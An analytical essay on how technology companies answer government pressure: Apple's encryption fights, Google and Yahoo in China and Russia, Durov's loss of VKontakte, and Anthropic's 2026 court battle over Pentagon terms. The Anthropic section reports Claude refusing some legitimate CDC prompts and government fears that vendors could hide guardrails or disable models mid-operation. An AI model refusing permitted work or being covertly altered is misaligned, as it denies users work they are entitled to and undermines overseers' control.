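Apple sells privacy as a feature, so a commercial motive could explain its resistance. Prosecutors made this argument in 2016, noting that Apple had marketed its products on the basis that it controlled access to them. In a Pew survey that February, 51% of Americans wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 38% did not, so the short-term incentive was weaker than prosecutors implied. Apple may have been thinking of its long-term reputation in many countries. A commercial motive fits its removal of ICEBlock well, since removing another developer's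 app did not weaken the encryption Apple advertises. It does not fit Apple's concession in China, which involved the same kind of customer data that Apple defended in Britain.

A product's technical design determines what a government can obtain immediately, but it offers limited protection against an order to change the design. Apple could not decrypt Farook's phone on request, but it could still sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode. Advanced Data Protection closed a similar gap for cloud data by leaving the keys only with customers, and the British government responded by demanding that Apple keep the ability to decrypt. A company that says it cannot comply therefore also relies on courts or legislators to let it keep the design that prevents compliance. The same would apply to an AI company that used technical limits to support its safety promises.

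Building a new capability can also attract government demands to use it. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on customers' devices for images of child abuse, and critics warned that governments would want it to search for other things. Apple shelved the plan the following year (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). Apple already has a similar power over software through the App Store. Its control over which code runs on an iPhone kept the FBI from running its own, but also made Apple the company officials could ask to remove an app.

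Dependence on a market explains Apple's conduct in China best, but market size alone does not explain why Apple resisted some governments and not others. Apple fought the American government in 2016, even though the United States accounted for about 35% of its sales that fiscal year and greater China for 22%. The important difference was how much power officials had over Apple's business. American prosecutors could not stop people from buying iPhones, and a judge would decide whether their demand was lawful. Chinese officials could close a service without a comparable court fight, as they did with Apple's book and film stores in 2016, and Apple also assembled most of its phones in China. Britain had less of both kinds of leverage, and Apple could meet much of its demand by giving up one feature there.

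By 2025 the US government had also gained leverage over Apple, because the president was deciding which tariffs would apply to iPhones made abroad. This may have made Apple more willing to make a small concession by removing ICEBlock, but no public evidence shows that tariffs influenced the decision. Apple may have agreed with officials about the app's risks, or decided that one app was not worth a dispute. It had also removed a Russian opposition app under pressure in 2021.

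Apple responded differently in China than in the encryption disputes mostly because of how much it depended on things officials could withhold and whether it had access to independent courts. The design of its systems affected how much Apple would have to change to comply, and the commercial value of privacy gave it a reason to refuse.

Apple's fear of repeated orders in 2016 supports the prediction that companies resist when concessions invite further demands. The contrast with China supports the prediction that companies resist when they can turn to courts and allies. Apple's removal of ICEBlock is evidence against this second prediction, because Apple had access to American courts and chose not to use them.

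## Google in China and Russia

In January 2006 Google was in a US court fighting a Justice Department subpoena for search records. The same month it launched google.cn, a search site for China that left out results the Chinese government prohibited. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so Google had no prospect of overturning the censorship rules in court. Russian courts have given foreign technology companies little more protection. In both countries Google could comply, refuse and be punished, or leave, and at different times it did all three.

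### The censored search site

Google had offered Chinese-language search since 2000 from servers abroad, with no staff in China. Schrage (2006) told Congress in *Testimony of Google Inc* that the service became completely unavailable in China in the fall of 2002. Google declined to compromise, and access mostly returned within about two weeks.

The later interference was harder to wait out. Chinese internet providers filtered traffic at the border, which made google.com unreachable about 10% of the time. Its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%. Schrage blamed Google's loss of market share mainly on the slow service, though he acknowledged that Baidu had also improved its product and spent heavily on marketing.

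A site hosted in China would avoid the border filters, but it needed a license, and license holders had to censor themselves. Google estimated that the censorship would affect fewer than 2% of searches. It promised to tell users when it had removed results and to keep the uncensored google.com available. It also kept Gmail and its blogging service outside China, because the police could have demanded users' data from a local office. In *Google in China*, McLaughlin (2006) conceded that filtering compromised the company's mission but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population did so "far more severely".

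Schrage also openly acknowledged the commercial motive. China was a huge market, and Google's main competitors were already there. Yahoo and Microsoft had recently begun offering censored services, according to the OpenNet Initiative, an academic project that tracked internet filtering. Google's entry therefore combined capitulation with bandwagoning for profit, and keeping Gmail abroad was a hedge.

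### Yahoo and Shi Tao

Yahoo had taken no such precaution with email. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a New York website details of restrictions on the Chinese press around the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square protests. That April, the Beijing State Security Bureau demanded information about the account, and Yahoo's Chinese office supplied it. Police detained Shi in November, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, as CECC's *Chinese Authorities Release Journalist and Democracy Advocate Shi Tao Early* (2013) recounts.

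Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, argued that American companies in China had to obey Chinese law or leave (*Testimony of Michael Callahan*, 2006). He also told Congress that Yahoo had known nothing about the nature of the investigation, but the written demand had referred to suspected disclosure of state secrets to foreigners. Lantos (2007), who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that Chinese authorities commonly used this charge against political activists.

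In *Testimony of Michael J. Callahan* (2007), Callahan apologized for not correcting the record sooner but maintained that Yahoo had not known the case was political. Lantos seems to have had the stronger argument. The dispute may not have mattered much to the staff in Beijing, who risked prison if they refused to comply, whether or not they recognized the charge. Callahan said he could not ask them to "put their own freedom at risk".

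He gave that testimony on November 6, 2007. Two days later Yahoo refused to obey the US government's secret surveillance directives, in the case that it eventually lost. Yahoo, with the same general counsel, was therefore willing to resist the US government but not China's. In the United States it would get a hearing before a judge and risked at most a fine, while in China the police could arrest its employees before any hearing.

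Later that month, Yahoo settled a lawsuit by the families of Shi and another imprisoned user, Wang Xiaoning. Shi left prison in August 2013. By the time of the hearings, Yahoo had already merged its Chinese business into the Chinese company Alibaba and held one of Alibaba's four board seats. Yahoo could urge Alibaba to apply strict standards to police demands, but it no longer ran the service. Selling to a local company protected Yahoo's own staff but not its Chinese users.

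The criticism of Yahoo, Google and Microsoft led them to found the Global Network Initiative in October 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. CPJ (2008), a press freedom group that helped found it, described two years of intense negotiations over the initiative's principles. Members must challenge government requests for private data that they think breach international human rights law, according to EDRi's *Internet giants gather for freedom of speech* (2008).

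This was the closest the companies came to an alliance against foreign governments. It gave them a shared standard and made it more embarrassing to hand over data without asking questions. But it could not protect an employee in Beijing from arrest. Baidu was also not a member, so the Chinese government could do without all three companies if it had to.

### Google's withdrawal from mainland search

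On January 12, 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. Google believed a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers had reached only two accounts and seen subject lines and account details but not the messages themselves. Separately, other people had been reading the email of dozens of activists and their supporters abroad, probably with stolen passwords or malicious software.

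Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) cited the attacks, the surveillance and a year of tightening limits on online speech as reasons to stop censoring google.cn. China had, for example, blocked YouTube in 2009. The post did not directly accuse the Chinese government of the attacks, and the government denied involvement. Google had censored google.cn for four years without reaching a stable arrangement with the government, which fits the prediction that companies resist when they expect more demands.

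Chinese officials told Google that self-censorship was not negotiable. On March 22 Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, which has a separate legal system. Officials then threatened not to renew the company's license, and in June Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reported. The government renewed the license in July.

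Google withdrew only part of its business from China. It intended to keep its researchers and sales staff in the country, where officials could still act against them. Google's update to *A new approach to China* (2010) stressed that executives in the United States had made all the decisions and that none of its employees in China "can, or should," be held responsible for them.

Advertisers left Google quickly. The research firm Analysys put Google's share of Chinese search revenue at 35.6% at the end of 2009, and CIO's *Google search share falls again in China* (2010) put it at 24.2% by the second quarter of 2010. For the last quarter, *Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market* (2011) reported 19.6% and Netimperative reported 23.1%, though both cite Analysys. Both gave Baidu more than 70%. An analyst said in a BusinessWeek article copied by the University at Buffalo that "Baidu is willing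 to do whatever the government wants." Microsoft also stayed in China and ran a censored version of Bing there.

These figures exaggerate how many users Google lost because they measure revenue. Google handled 18.9% of searches in China in 2009, against Baidu's 76%, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Baidu widens search market share over Google, Bing and Yahoo in 2009* (2010). Most Chinese users had already chosen a compliant rival before Google withdrew.

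Google was giving up a growing business in China. Its share of Chinese search revenue rose from 15% in mid-2006 to more than a third by the end of 2009, according to testimony to the USCC (2010), a commission that advises Congress on China. This growth is evidence against some critics' suspicion that Google was presenting a commercial failure as a matter of principle. But Google could easily afford to leave, since analysts estimated its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of almost $24 billion worldwide.

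### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept reported that Google had been secretly building a censored search app for China since 2017. The app, code-named Dragonfly, would block searches on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. A prototype also linked each search to the user's phone number. That would have undone the precaution Google took in 2006, because the police could have asked Google who had searched for a banned topic, much as they had asked Yahoo about Shi Tao's account.

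More than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over the ethics of their work, and several resigned. Human rights groups objected, and Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended it that October as an exploration of what was possible and said the company could answer well over 99% of queries.

According to The Intercept, work on Dragonfly largely stopped in December 2018, after Google's privacy staff complained about being bypassed and engineers lost access to an important source of data. In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

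The prospect of returning to a market with hundreds of millions of users was enough for Google to start this project, without threats from Chinese officials. Schweller thought Walt's theory left out this kind of bandwagoning. Google's exit from China had lasted only until its managers reconsidered it. Employees and American politicians then opposed the project, which Chinese courts could not do.

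### The Navalny app

Russia used threats more directly. In 2021 supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny distributed an app that recommended the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party in each district. Russia had outlawed Navalny's organizations as extremist. On August 19 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered Apple and Google to disable the app, and on September 16 it threatened large fines, according to Meduza (2021), an independent Russian news outlet.

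Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores on September 17, 2021, the first day of voting. That week, bailiffs visited Google's Moscow office, and a lawmaker said the companies' staff could face criminal charges. *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021) cites a person close to Google who said officials had threatened to imprison Google's local employees.

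In March 2022, the Washington Post reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents turned up there, according to Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown*, which cites the Post's story. Apple's representative in Moscow reportedly received similar threats. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but several news organizations independently reported such threats, and a lawmaker had made one in public.

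Threatening a local employee works because the managers who make the decisions are usually out of the government's reach. Google's executives in California risked a fine and some bad publicity by refusing, while a colleague in Moscow risked years in prison. In 2010, Google announced that its Chinese staff had played no part in its decision. Such a statement may help protect employees from punishment for a decision, but it doesn't stop officials from threatening them to get the decision changed.

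Russian officials evidently understood the value of local staff. *Russia*, an extract from the Post's investigation (Miller and Menn, 2022), reports that Moscow ordered 13 of the largest technology companies to keep employees in the country, a requirement executives called the "hostage law".

The earlier model shows roughly how much difference this makes. With independent courts, a lone company might expect a punishment of 200 to be upheld half the time. If the punishment is certain, complying is worth 20 + 200 = 220. Refusing is worth at most 60 + 40 = 100, even when no rival will step in, so a united industry would still comply. A company that has already moved its staff and money out of the country faces almost no punishment, so its only reason to comply is the value of the market. With these numbers, it would refuse if the market were worth less than 60. Leaving before the agents arrive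 can therefore give a company some of the protection that courts provide elsewhere.

### Google's Russian bankruptcy

Russia's demands continued after Google removed the app. On December 24, 2021, a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion rubles, then about $98 million, for repeatedly failing to delete other banned content. It fined Meta 2 billion rubles the same day. Earlier fines had been small enough to ignore. The December fines were the first in Russia based on a company's revenue, under a law that allowed fines of 5% to 10% of it, according to JURIST's *Russia imposes fines on Google and Meta* (2021). Google's fine was just over 8% of its Russian turnover, according to a Reuters calculation reported by CEETV.

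Google became less accommodating after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It suspended advertising and app sales in Russia, restricted state-linked channels on YouTube, and did not pay the fine by the March deadline. In May bailiffs opened a case to collect the money, and the authorities seized the Russian subsidiary's bank account. Meyer (2022), in *Google just declared bankruptcy in Russia*, quotes Google as saying that the seizure had made it "untenable" to pay staff and suppliers. Owners of YouTube channels that Google had blocked were also suing the subsidiary, and according to Meduza (2023), those suits had led to its accounts being frozen.

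The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, reporting assets of 3.5 billion rubles, less than half of the December fine. A court declared it bankrupt in October 2023. The seizure was probably the immediate cause of the bankruptcy, but Google had already stopped most of its business in Russia and had less reason to rescue the subsidiary.

Google's free services, including Search, YouTube and Gmail, kept working in Russia. The government had already seized Google's bank account, which left it with little leverage over the company inside Russia beyond blocking those services. Google had done roughly the reverse in China, where it closed its search site but kept an office.

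The Russian subsidiary's liquidators have since pursued Google's assets in France and Belgium. In December 2025 they obtained a freeze on the shares of Google's French subsidiary while trying to recover a dividend of about €110 million that the Russian unit had paid in 2021, according to the law firm Noerr (2025). Leaving a country therefore does not necessarily protect all of a company's assets, although the freeze is provisional and foreign courts may refuse to enforce the Russian judgment.

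### Durov and VKontakte

Pavel Durov co-founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and managed it from St. Petersburg. He could not run it from a headquarters in another country. After disputed elections in December 2011, the Federal Security Service (FSB) asked him to block opposition groups on the site. Durov refused and publicly mocked the request with a picture of a dog in a hood. Armed police came to his apartment, but he did not open the door and they eventually left.

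Durov's ownership was the easier target because he held only about 12% of VKontakte. In April 2013 his co-founders sold their 48% to an investment fund widely thought to have Kremlin ties. That December, by his account, the FSB demanded personal data on the organizers of Ukrainian protest groups. He refused, and in January 2014 he sold his stake to an associate of Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin. VKontakte dismissed him as chief executive that April, and he left Russia. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, describes this as a government takeover that forced the founder into exile.

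Durov was also in a business dispute with the investment fund, which accused him of developing his messaging app, Telegram, at VKontakte's expense. Most of what is known about the FSB's demands comes from Durov, although he published documents to support his account. Political pressure and the business dispute probably both contributed to his removal.

Google could lose its Russian subsidiary and remain one of the world's richest companies, but Durov lost his whole company over his refusals. Those refusals protected users only while he ran VKontakte, which human rights groups later criticized for helping the police prosecute people over their posts. The American intermediaries Rozenshtein describes could rely on courts to protect their owners during a dispute. In Russia, a change of owners was enough for the state to get what Durov withheld, without a rival service to supply it.

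Durov resisted more successfully from abroad for a while. Telegram refused to give the FSB its encryption keys, and Russia began trying to block the app in 2018, but the block worked so badly that the regulator abandoned it in 2020. Yet Telegram suspended Navalny's voting bot in September 2021, a day after Apple and Google removed his app. Durov cited Russian rules against campaigning during the vote, and noted that Telegram depended on the two companies' app stores. Russia could therefore put pressure on Telegram through Apple's and Google's employees in Moscow, even though Telegram had none there.

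### The effects of exit

Google's withdrawal from mainland search gave users little direct protection. The company had already kept Gmail out of China, which did more than the withdrawal to prevent another case like Shi Tao's but could not stop hackers from attacking Google's systems from outside. After the withdrawal, Google no longer censored results itself, but Chinese filters still blocked sensitive searches on its Hong Kong site. By mid-2014 China had blocked nearly all of Google's services.

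There is no sign that Google's exit moderated the Chinese government's conduct. Officials tightened the censorship rules over the following decade. Baidu took much of Google's business, and because most people already used Baidu, the government had a reason not to bargain with Google.

Russia had a harder time replacing YouTube. The government banned Facebook and Instagram in March 2022 but didn't restrict YouTube until 2024, probably in part because domestic video sites were much less popular. Even after two years of restrictions, YouTube reached 22.4 million people a day in Russia in May 2026, up 4% since January, according to CNews' *Аудитория YouTube в России продолжает расти, несмотря на «замедления»* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Россияне вопреки блокировкам стали на четверть больше смотреть YouTube* (2026) reported that YouTube users averaged 99 minutes a day in the first half of the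 year, up 24%, while the average for the Russian site Rutube fell to 41 minutes.

The people still using YouTube may be only the most determined viewers, and neither figure measures how many others stopped watching after 2024. VK Video, VKontakte's sister service, also claimed rapid growth. Still, Google's refusal to delete banned videos seems to have kept more information available in Russia than its departure did in China. People would go to some trouble to reach YouTube, and after 2022 the Russian government had few ways left to punish Google for providing it.

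Apple and Google's removal of Navalny's app supports the prediction that companies align with a government when they have no courts or allies to turn to. Google's 2010 withdrawal from China supports the prediction that companies resist when concessions seem to invite more demands. The prediction that weak companies align first fits less well, because Durov refused demands from a state that could take his company, while Apple and Google, which were far richer, gave in.

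## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

Google could leave China and Russia and keep most of its business, but Anthropic's dispute in 2026 was with the government of its home country. Anthropic could not easily leave, though it could go to independent courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused to drop two restrictions. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor.

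### The contract and the two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons operate without human involvement. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance with these restrictions in place.

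In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency could, for example, keep a promise to obey the law and still use a model to combine records it already holds lawfully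 into detailed profiles of millions of people.

A Pentagon spokesperson, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" directive on January 9, 2026. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Press reports about the negotiations annoyed both sides.

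### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

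These two threats are hard to reconcile. Using the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. A product can be both essential and unreliable, but a government that believed this would hardly want to get rid of it. The threats make more sense as two ways of pressuring Anthropic to accept the terms. Using the Act would also have ruled out Amodei's repeated offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth did not invoke the Act.

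Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and ordered companies doing business with the military not to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies began to comply that day. State Department officials, for example, told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

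On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. The first law, Section 3252 of the military procurement code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from work on national security systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under it. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 9 Anthropic sued in San Francisco over most of these measures and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the designation under the 2018 law.

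| Measure | Scope | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's products | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Designation under Section 3252 | No work for Anthropic on national security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
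| Designation under the 2018 law | No Claude in the Pentagon's systems or supply chain | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, with a request for rehearing pending |

### The Pentagon's case

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interrupt an operation.

A developer acting in good faith may train a model to refuse certain requests and find that it also refuses legitimate ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, on the "deeply sobering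 prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

Michael also believed that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. By his account, its negotiators said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this to be flexible, but a commander could reasonably object to needing a vendor's permission during an operation.

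Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. The company did nothing to stop that use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection to it.

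The Pentagon's strongest technical argument concerns future models. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on a classified system, but it trains each new version, and even a model's developers do not fully understand how it works. Lawfare describes the government's fear that Anthropic would build undisclosed guardrails into its products. The Pentagon could avoid this risk by keeping the old model, but the D.C. Circuit's majority said the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

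Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supplied. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) also defends the government's position. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, and filed a brief for the government. He agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product that operations depend on.

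These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to declare Anthropic a security risk, since the company had offered to help with an orderly transition. The government also had a more direct way to reduce the risk of interruption. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that the military depends on. Such a rule would not have settled the dispute over the two restrictions, and it might not catch a hidden change, but it applies to every vendor and does not require excluding any.

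### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before March 2, even though the two restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon granted the clearance and the contract. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael said in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

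On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and might then have quietly made a deal. Her reading seems more plausible than the idea that Michael was close to signing a contract with a company he expected to commit sabotage. He may instead have seen the designation as a way to get better terms, which would make it coercion more than retaliation.

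The government also said it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused without speaking publicly. In a separate filing, it said Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company the designation. That reading goes a little far, because Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that it could avoid the designation by accepting. The filing is better evidence that the government's justification had changed by the time the case reached court.

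Michael's technical claims also changed. In his memorandum, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation, and he repeated this in a court declaration on March 17. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust in the company.

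Anthropic's second main complaint was the lack of notice. It received the memorandum on March 19, more than two weeks after the designation, according to its petition as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if the Pentagon had shown it the memorandum before the designation.

The third was that Hegseth had misused both laws. Anthropic said Congress wrote them to stop hostile actors from secretly tampering with government systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped some of its own safeguards. Its rules for Section 3252 call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this assessment while negotiating with the company. He said a reorganization had given his office the job. Hegseth also had to tell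 Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss any.

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the three measures before her on March 26. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation. The injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27 but still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by ordinary means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

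The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly. At the argument on May 19, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. She joined Katsas in upholding the designation on September 25, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

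Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The 2018 law applies to any person and includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority used the ordinary dictionary meanings, in which to manipulate is to arrange or control something skillfully and to deny is to decline to grant something. Under those definitions, Anthropic does both when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority said its motives did not matter. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, the narrower law.

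Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law covers deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Otherwise any contractor that openly enforces a restriction the Pentagon dislikes becomes a security risk, and whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees that Congress had different threats in mind. So does CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

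Although the missing word "adversary" gives the majority a real textual argument, Henderson's reading seems better overall. Most software vendors restrict how customers may use their products, and Congress probably did not mean to let the Pentagon treat all of them as supply chain risks.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

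Both findings could be partly right, because the courts were reviewing different measures. Anthropic's refusal could explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude or why a military contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal basis for that ban on contractors. But the courts' findings on motive cannot be fully reconciled, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for largely the same reasons.

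The D.C. Circuit's majority and Lin also disagreed about notice. The majority thought any error was harmless, because Anthropic got the Pentagon's reasons on March 19, responded, and failed to persuade Hegseth, who refused in June to reconsider. Lin would not assume that an earlier response would have failed too. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in which the court said the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai before labeling it a Chinese military company.

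The majority and Lin disagreed on these points because the majority thought courts should defer more to the Pentagon's assessments of national security. Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference, but she gave more weight to signs that its stated reasons were a pretext.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, overlooked evidence of retaliation in the Pentagon's own words, and left an American company with less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations receive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.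 The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

### The cost to Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times as much. It also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against these figures. If they are roughly right, losing other customers threatened Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon's own spending.

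Some of this damage appeared within weeks. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, as did investors. Trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

The March injunction limited Anthropic's losses. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown by the spring and its valuation had risen, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the designation, so its growth doesn't rule out a large loss. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. That claim is hard to check, and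 the net cost would also depend on how many customers chose Anthropic because it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

Accounts differ on whether the government canceled Anthropic's contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after the designation. But the government told the California court, while the injunction was in force, that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

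The September ruling could cause some of the losses that Lin's injunction prevented. The surviving designation covers only the Pentagon's supply chain, so contractors may still use Claude for unrelated business. But keeping Claude out of only part of a company takes effort, and a mistake could be expensive. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advises contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. If many do so, they will voluntarily produce part of the effect of Hegseth's contractor ban, which Lin struck down.

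### Continued government use of Claude

The Pentagon could replace Claude, but doing so took longer than planned. Its 180-day deadline passed at the beginning of September. That month its chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic and that he expected the rest to move by the end of the month, as Constantin reports.

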